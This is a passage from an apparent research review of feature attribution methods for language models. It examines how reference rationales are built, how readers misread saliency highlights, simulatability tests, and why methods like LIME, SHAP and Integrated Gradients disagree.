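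An annotator's rationale also may not show how they arrived at the label, and is better understood as a justification for it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered.

Some recent studies, including *LIME-LLM* (2026) and Mihaila, use reference rationales that a language model generated and two people checked. Agreement between the checkers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.84 for film sentiment and 0.64 for judgments of grammar. For HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, agreement among the original three annotators was only 0.46. Part of this gap may be due to the procedure rather than the task, because two people who review the same suggested answer are likely to agree more than people who start from unmarked text.

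In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) used only models to produce the reference labels. They joined 2,000 story passages to unrelated science passages and followed each pair with a question about the science. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking marked the tokens in the science passage that were necessary to answer correctly, and the reference labels are the tokens that both marked. The two models agreed closely, with a token F1 of 0.91. One table caption nevertheless calls the labels "human-annotated tokens".

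These labels record what two language models marked as good evidence. They contain no information about the models being explained, which included GPT-J (2021) and Llama 3.1 70B (2024). The high agreement between the labelers is also weak support for the labels, because both labelers come from OpenAI and may share the same tendencies. Part of the test doesn't depend on the labels, since the story is irrelevant to the question by design. But a model that learned where photosynthesis takes place during training could answer without using either passage, and a faithful explanation would then assign little importance to the marked tokens.

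The score itself has a separate problem. If a_i is the share of the total attribution that token i receives, S the set of labeled tokens and T the story, it is

$$\text{DSA}=\sum_{i\in S}a_i-\sum_{j\in T}a_j$$

HETA's attribution scores are never negative, and the shares add up to 1, so DSA cannot exceed 1. The published results for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10, so they must be on a different scale or contain an error. This makes the comparison with other methods hard to interpret.

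### How readers interpret colored words

Even perfect scores can mislead if readers misjudge the colors that represent them. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English review sentences with colored words. They asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence was to the model, which the word's color already showed. The researchers assigned the colors at random, then fitted a statistical model to find out what besides color influenced the ratings.

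Color had by far the largest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger colored area, and then fell. Words in longer sentences received lower ratings. Strongly positive or negative words received higher ones, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what mattered. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important.

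A second study used German sentences with a fact-checking task (25 people), and a third used English reviews with real Integrated Gradients scores (60 people). Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies, sentence length in two, and sentiment only in the first.

The last study also tested two remedies. Bar charts above the words removed the effect of word length, since every word has the same space for its bar, but people still tended to judge a word relative to the others in its sentence. Adjusting the colors to offset the predicted errors stopped ratings from drifting over the session, but word length then distorted them in a different way.

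In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the color of one word changes how important a neighboring word seems, such as whether the color of "New" affects how people rate "York". They collected ratings for words in 150 Wikipedia sentences from 64 people who saw random colors and 36 who saw SHAP scores. They distinguished neighbors that form a common phrase with the rated word from those that don't.

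With random colors, people rated a word closer to the importance of its left neighbor when the two were in the same phrase, so a dark "New" made a moderately colored "York" seem more important. A dark neighbor outside the phrase made the word seem less important by contrast. With SHAP scores, the effects within phrases came from the neighbor on the right and went in both directions. The evidence that neighbors matter is therefore better than the evidence for any particular pattern. Two of the three significant neighbor effects in the first experiment had p-values of 0.038 and 0.049, close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect of word length was much clearer than the neighbor effects and appeared again in both experiments.

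These results are relevant to the choice of unit. If readers partly merge the colors within a phrase, many will miss the difference between separate scores for "New" and "York". Giving "New York" one score and one color would avoid this, though neither study tested phrase highlights. Larger units also have larger colored areas, which may make them seem more important than they are. In the crowdworker study described earlier, sentence highlights had no significant advantage over token highlights. Bars of equal width, one per phrase, seem a sensible compromise.

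When token scores are never negative, summing them within each word favors words with many tokens. Those words tend to be long, so a heatmap may exaggerate their importance further.

### Predicting the model's answers

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. It measures what the reader learned about the model, whether or not the explanation seemed convincing. In the film review about Iran, a reader who saw only "disappointed" highlighted would expect the prediction to stay the same if "Iran" were replaced with "Hawaii", but it would change.

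Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used this test to compare attribution scores with models' own written rationales. They took 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passages from SQuAD 2.0. A second model, GPT-5 mini (2025), saw the passage and the first model's answer to one question, then predicted its answer to the other. It did this once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one. The measure is the gain in accuracy:

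$$\Delta=\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without explanation}$$

For the attribution scores, they ran MExGen and put the top-scored text into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the gain in exact matches, in percentage points, for three models from 2024:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
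| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top sentence and its top tokens | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top-scored text, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's rationale, written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning, written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Sentences were far more useful than tokens. This is partly a comparison of quantity, since a sentence contains more information than a single token, but quantity can't fully explain the result because adding the top tokens to the top sentence reduced the gain for every model. More fluent wording did not help either.

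Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of the gain came from information about the passage rather than about the particular model. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. In one published example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the follow-up question is when that office was founded, so the reasoning nearly reveals that the model will decline to answer.

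Hong and Roth also trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three, with and without explanations in its training data. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the imitation. For attribution scores, the results of the two tests were weakly or negatively correlated, so the advantage of sentence scores may be specific to the first test.

Both tests use language models as readers, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely the results match human understanding. GPT-5 mini received the explanations as plain sentences, not as colors that a reader could misjudge. A person looking at a heatmap of the same scores might learn less from them, or might notice that a highlighted word makes no sense as evidence.

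## Why methods and evaluations disagree

Two attribution methods often give different scores to the same words in the same text. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use tools such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often see the results conflict. In a follow-up survey, 86% of the answers about how to resolve these conflicts were either arbitrary rules, such as relying on a favorite method, or admissions of not knowing what to do.

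The studies that compare attribution methods conflict as well. Some researchers recommend gradient methods over methods that remove words, while others recommend the reverse.

### Measuring disagreement

Nearly all the interviewees (24 of 25) said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. A LIME score is a coefficient in a linear model, for example, while SHAP scores divide up a probability. Instead, they compare which features come out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of top-k features that two explanations have in common:

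$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{k}$$

Here A_k and B_k are the sets of k features with the largest absolute scores in each explanation. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both explanations. Sign agreement requires the same sign instead, and signed rank agreement requires the same rank and sign.

In "The film was not good", occlusion gives "not" 0.85 and "good" 0.30, while Shapley values give them 0.475 and −0.075. With k = 2, feature agreement and rank agreement are both 1, but the other two measures are 0.5 because the two methods give "good" opposite signs.

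Another approach is to compare the whole ranking. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, used Kendall's rank correlation. If two methods put C pairs of tokens in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then for n tokens

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It counts every pair of words equally, including pairs that no reader would look at. Suppose two methods choose the same top ten words in the same order for a 200-word review and rank the other 190 at random. The expected correlation is about 0.10, although a heatmap of the top ten words would look the same for both. In a real example from Neely and colleagues, six explanations for the sentence "Technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial" highlighted roughly the same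 words, but their average correlation was 0.01.

Top-k measures focus on the words that people look at, but they need a comparison with chance. If k is 11 and the text has 44 words, two random explanations share 25% of their top words on average, and about 2% of the top words have the same rank in both.

### How far methods agree

Neely and colleagues compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, attention and two fast versions of SHAP. They applied these methods to DistilBERT (2019) and an older recurrent network, using 500 texts from each of five datasets. These are some of the average correlations:

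| Pair of methods | DistilBERT, film reviews | DistilBERT, sentence pairs | Recurrent network, film reviews | Recurrent network, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
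| LIME and attention | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

On DistilBERT, methods agreed even moderately only when one built on the other, as Grad-SHAP does on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP does on DeepLIFT. The same methods agreed much better on the recurrent network, at least for film reviews, so disagreement depends on the model as well as on the methods.

Krishna and colleagues found similar conflicts for a recurrent network that sorts news articles by topic. They compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average text length, and found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Two methods can choose the same 11 words and still have a rank agreement of zero if they rank every word differently, so the researchers overstate the problem when they interpret this result as disagreement about more than 90% of the top words. Feature agreement, which ignores order, was as high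 as 0.61, for plain gradients and gradient × input, against 0.25 by chance.

LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works by removing features, agreed much better on photographs, with a feature agreement of 0.95 when each unit was a region of the picture. The larger units may have contributed, but the model and data were also different.

### Different questions, different scores

Methods can disagree because they answer different questions. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with simulated tables of numbers. One of their features has an average value of 2, and the output rises by 1 whenever the feature rises by 1. If the feature's value in some case is 2.5, three different scores are all correct:

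| Question | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the output change with the feature? | Gradient | 1 |
| How much does the feature add compared with a value of zero? | Gradient × input, or Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline | 2.5 |
| How much does it add compared with its average value? | Integrated Gradients with an average baseline, or SHAP | 0.5 |

Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement. In their simulations, most methods' scores for a feature correlated with its true effect across 1,000 test cases, provided the inputs were standardized. Constant shifts in the scores don't affect their measure, but they can change which feature ranks highest in a single case, which matters to someone reading a heatmap.

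Plain gradients were poor at measuring a feature's effect in a particular case, but for linear effects they were nearly perfect at separating features that influenced the output from features that never did. A developer looking for irrelevant inputs might therefore prefer gradients, even though they are poor at explaining individual decisions.

The simulated features did not interact, and Koenen and Wright did not test text. In the film sentence, occlusion and Shapley values disagree about the sign of the attribution for "good", even though both remove words by deleting them. Baselines therefore can't explain all the disagreement between methods for language models.

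Sarpong and Commey list five choices that determine an attribution score: what counts as a missing feature, the reference input, the path between the reference and the real input, the altered inputs to test, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. Two methods that use the same formula can give different scores just because they define a missing feature differently. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "York" and 0 otherwise. For the text "New York", Shapley values with blanks for missing words give "New" 0 and "York" 1. Another method might fill the gaps with likely words instead. If "York" follows "New" 60% of the time and almost never appears otherwise, the average output is 0.6 when only "New" is present. The Shapley values are then 0.3 for "New" and 0.7 for "York", because "New" makes "York" more likely, even though the classifier ignores "New".

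When two methods are meant to approximate the same quantity, a large disagreement means that at least one of them must be a poor approximation. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate SHAP values, but on DistilBERT their correlation was never above 0.18 on any of the five datasets. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct, but it does make sense in cases like this one.

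### Nouns, determiners and punctuation

Some disagreements follow a grammatical pattern. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) studied DistilBERT on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with human rationales. They trained the model ten times and analyzed the one whose attribution scores differed least from the others'. They took the four highest-scoring tokens from each of six attribution methods, because annotators marked four words on average. In one 13-token example, 12 tokens were in at least one method's top four.

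The methods fell into two groups. Plain gradients, LIME and Partition SHAP favored kinds of words similar to those that people marked. Gradient × input and two versions of Integrated Gradients chose more stop words (common words such as "the" and "is"), and punctuation made up roughly 10% of their top four tokens. The version of Integrated Gradients that multiplied the gradients by the input, as the usual definition does, was closer to the first group than the version that did not.

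Kamp and colleagues compared the groups' preferences for stop words, punctuation and parts of speech, placing people in the same group as plain gradients, LIME and Partition SHAP. Of the 36 comparisons between the groups, 25 were statistically significant, but none of the comparisons within a group were. The published test statistics match those obtained by treating each percentage as a count out of 100 tokens, although each method selected nearly 40,000. The differences between the groups are therefore more certain than the p-values suggest, but the tests could easily have missed smaller differences within each group.

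The methods disagreed most clearly on noun phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". Kamp and colleagues looked at 1,963 of these phrases in which plain gradients, gradient × input, LIME and Partition SHAP had each selected at least one word. Plain gradients selected the noun in 1,951 of them. In 899 of those, gradient × input selected the determiner.

In some of these 899 cases, gradient × input selected both words. It selected 60% of the words across all the phrases, which means it selected both words in about 20% of phrases. So in roughly a quarter of the phrases, gradient × input selected only the determiner, while plain gradients almost always selected the noun.

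Kamp and colleagues suggest that some methods find the approximate location of an important word instead of the word itself. This could also explain the preference for punctuation. Nearly every example consists of two sentences that end in full stops, so a full stop is unlikely to reveal the label. But a network could use the position of a full stop to collect information about the sentence, so a high score there is not necessarily an error.

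### Choosing how many words to highlight

A comparison of top-k words also depends on k. Common choices include a fixed number, a percentage of the text length, and the number of words that score above a threshold. A fixed threshold tends to select fewer words in longer texts, because the scores are smaller.

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) proposes choosing k separately for each method and sentence. The rule selects every token that scores higher than both of its neighbors and higher than the sentence's average. Suppose the words in "The film was not good" score 0.02, 0.10, 0.03, 0.50 and 0.35, for an average of 0.20. The rule selects only "not", so k is 1. It excludes "film", which scores higher than its neighbors but below the average, and "good", which scores above the average but lower than "not".

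The rule avoids highlighting several words for what may be a single cue, but in this example it drops the second most important word and hides the phrase "not good". Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that isolated words may not match how people group words into phrases.

To compare methods, they define the relevance r(w) of a word as the share of methods that select it, and average this over all words that at least one method selects:

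$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\sum_w r(w)}{\text{number of words with } r(w)>0}$$

For two methods, this equals (1 + IoU)/2, where IoU is the intersection over union of their selections. Two methods that disagree completely therefore score 0.5 rather than 0.

On e-SNLI, the new rule improved agreement mainly for gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, and mostly over a small fixed k. The gain over a fixed k of 4 was at most 0.02 for any pair of methods, and there was no gain over a fixed k above 5. The rule also selected about seven tokens per example for these two methods, and larger selections overlap more by chance. Random selections of four tokens have an agreement of about 0.54. When Kamp and colleagues later shuffled the two methods' scores and applied the rule again, agreement with the original selections was 0.59 to 0.60, so chance agreement rose by more than the observed gain over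 k = 4.

### Do spans reduce disagreement?

If one method selects "the" and another selects "ships" from the same phrase, they disagree about the word but agree about the phrase. In the 2024 study, Kamp and colleagues therefore used a parser to divide the text into short phrases, or spans, with an average of 15.3 spans for 24.4 tokens. A span counted as selected if it contained at least one selected token. Unlike direct and summed scoring, this approach gave the spans no scores of their own.

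With k chosen by the peak rule, average agreement rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for spans. In terms of IoU, that is a rise from 0.22 to 0.38. However, there are fewer spans than tokens, so chance agreement rises too, and the result depends on how one estimates chance:

| | Tokens | Spans |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between methods | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Chance level for a fixed k of 4 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
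| Gain over this level | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Average agreement with shuffled scores | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Gain over shuffled scores | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The fixed-k comparison favors spans because it assumes that each method selects 23% of them, but with the peak rule, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients selected more than 40%. Shuffling a method's scores and reapplying the rule gives a fairer estimate because it accounts for these larger selections. On that basis, spans have no clear advantage.

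Kamp and colleagues then improved the rule by comparing each peak with the average of the positive scores only. This reduced k to between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens, depending on the method. The next table takes each method's agreement with the method closest to it and subtracts its agreement with its own shuffled scores:

| Method | Gain for tokens | Gain for spans |
|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.23 |
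| LIME | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gradient | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Gradient × input | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Using spans slightly increased agreement above chance for the two methods that agreed least with the others, but reduced it for the other four. With either unit, some pairs of methods agreed no better than shuffled scores.

Comparing methods by span therefore removes some conflicts that hardly matter to a reader, but these results don't show that it reduces disagreement overall. It can also hide conflicts that do matter. If one method highlights "no" in "no evidence" and another highlights "evidence", they agree at the span level even though the two highlights imply quite different things about the model. Kamp and colleagues similarly warn that confusing a noun with its modifier can be serious in some tasks.

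### Is agreement evidence of faithfulness?

Kamp and colleagues suggest that agreement between attribution methods can be indirect evidence of faithfulness, just as a scientific finding is more likely to be correct if researchers confirm it by different means. If most methods agree and one does not, the majority is probably more faithful. On this basis, they speculate that gradient × input and Integrated Gradients were among the less faithful methods in their study.

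The argument holds only if the methods make different mistakes. Suppose three methods each identify the most important word 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are right 78% of the time. If they always make the same errors, a majority vote is right only 70% of the time. LIME and Partition SHAP, which agreed best, both run the model on text with missing words, so both can go wrong when the model responds oddly to broken sentences. Kamp and colleagues also warn that some methods agree by design and that a representative set of methods is hard to assemble.

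Tests with known answers give mixed results. On random data, Kamp, Bakker and Blok found that the method that differed most from the others was usually the most biased. But with planted pairs of tokens, gradient size was much more accurate on BERT than the other three methods, so a majority vote could have gone against the best method.

Agreement also depends on the model. If the film classifier added a fixed amount for each word, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients would all give the same scores. Strong agreement may therefore mean that the model behaves simply near this input. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control during training. Agreement that developers have trained for is weaker evidence that the explanations are right, unless the developers also show that the model itself has become simpler.

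Neely and colleagues reject agreement between attribution methods as a test of faithfulness. Jain and Wallace had argued in 2019 that attention weights are a faithful explanation only if they correlate with other attribution scores. Neely and colleagues reply that the other methods barely correlate with one another, so none can serve as the standard. They also doubt that there is one ideal ranking of words by importance. If two words together create a contradiction, for example, it is unclear which should rank higher. They recommend trying several methods and asking people whether the results match their intuition, but this would test plausibility instead of faithfulness.

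### Opposite recommendations

Two studies from 2020 and 2022 show how evaluations can reach opposite conclusions. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, found that gradient methods did best overall. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, recommended SHAP and sampling and occlusion, the method that averages over replacement contexts. They concluded that gradient methods were not faithful. The studies differed in almost every respect:

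| | Atanasova and colleagues | Attanasio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT, a convolutional network and a recurrent network | BERT |
| Texts | sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets | English and Italian tweets, and invented sentences |
| Faithfulness test | mask the top-scored tokens in steps of 10% and measure the fall in performance | delete one token and measure the change in probability |
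| Human standard | words marked by annotators | the researchers' own expectations |
| Evidence | averages over whole test sets | individual examples |

A BERT classifier wrongly labeled the sentence "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. Deleting "woman" lowered the probability of that label by 0.48. SHAP gave "woman" a score of 0.78 and sampling and occlusion gave it 0.52, far above the other words. Plain gradients gave "woman" 0.27 and "smart" 0.25, but Integrated Gradients gave "woman" −0.20.

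Integrated Gradients clearly failed here, but the evidence against plain gradients is weaker. In all five English examples discussed in the main text, plain gradients, sampling and occlusion each gave the highest score to the token whose deletion lowered the probability most. SHAP did so in three, and in a fourth it gave that token and another word the same score. Attanasio and colleagues object that plain gradient scores were all positive and so could not show that a word such as "David" counted against the label. This objection is fair, but the sign of the scores doesn't matter for finding the most influential word.

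### Why evaluations conflict

Evaluations often measure different properties under the same name. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) introduced a faithfulness test that avoids deleting words. The test gives a multilingual model a sentence and its translation, matches the words between the two languages, and checks whether matching words receive similar attribution scores. It relies on the prediction assumption, because it supposes the model reasons the same way in both languages.

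They applied this test, comprehensiveness and sufficiency to multilingual BERT (2018) and XLM-R (2020), using sentence pairs. To measure plausibility, they used BERT models and the human rationales in e-SNLI. These are some of the results for explanations of the predicted class:

| Method | Similarity across languages | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Match with human rationales |
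|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient, vector length | **0.720** | 0.315 | **0.248** | 0.651 |
| Input × gradient, average | 0.059 | 0.295 | 0.281 | 0.395 |
| Saliency, vector length | 0.566 | **0.316** | 0.264 | **0.653** |
| Layer activation, vector length | 0.697 | 0.311 | 0.321 | 0.437 |
| Occlusion | 0.148 | 0.290 | 0.289 | 0.547 |
| LIME | 0.042 | 0.297 | 0.289 | 0.407 |

Input × gradient did best at giving matching words similar scores, while saliency gave the most plausible explanations. Zaman and Belinkov prefer the translation test to deletion tests, partly because it separates the methods more clearly. The standard deviation across methods was 0.25 for the translation test and at most 0.02 for the deletion tests.

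However, a large gap between methods is useful only if it reflects faithfulness. Layer activation had the second-highest similarity across languages, although it measures activity inside the network and does not use the output it is supposed to explain. A method could also score well on the translation test by always favoring nouns, since translation usually preserves them. The test therefore measures consistency, which a method can have without being faithful.

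The table also shows that, as with planted shortcuts, results depend on how a method combines the numbers for a token's embedding dimensions. Averaging them instead of taking the vector's length cut the similarity for input × gradient from 0.720 to 0.059, so two studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same method. Which methods did best also depended on the output being explained. When Zaman and Belinkov explained the model's loss (its error on the correct label) instead of the predicted class, versions of Integrated Gradients did best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

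The way a test removes text can also determine the result, as the comparisons between deleting words and replacing them with BERT's suggestions showed. Atanasova and colleagues masked many tokens at once, while Attanasio and colleagues deleted one at a time. These procedures can give opposite results when words are redundant.

The choice of unit or k can have a similar effect. Kamp and colleagues (2023) found that LIME and Partition SHAP matched human rationales well even when k was small, while gradient methods needed a larger k to do about as well. A study that highlights two words per sentence might therefore rank the methods differently from one that highlights eight.

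Results also depend on the model and task, even when everything else stays the same. In the translation test, average similarity with English was 0.36 to 0.41 for Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, but only 0.14 for Thai, 0.25 for Urdu and 0.27 for Swahili. The models were also less accurate in the last three languages. The low similarity may mean that the models process these translations differently, in which case a faithful method should give different scores.

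Similar conflicts arise for explanations that models write in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations from four models released in 2024. One metric averages three checks, such as whether the explanation contains enough information to answer questions about it. The other tests whether the model changes its answer when the explanation is rewritten to support a different one. The two metrics gave opposite results in about half of all cases.

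This figure partly reflects the threshold Dhaini and colleagues set for faithfulness. For the metric that averages three checks, they counted only the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful. If three quarters of explanations passed the other metric, the two would disagree on at least half of them, even if both ranked the explanations identically. If half passed, two unrelated metrics would also disagree half the time. The overall rate therefore can't show how differently the metrics rank explanations.

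The choice of metric still affected the models' accuracy. Dhaini and colleagues used each metric to select explanations for the examples in a prompt, then gave the models school math problems. For Mistral 7B, the explanations that scored highest on the averaging metric for faithfulness lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points compared with randomly chosen ones, while those selected with the rewriting metric lowered it by 41 points.
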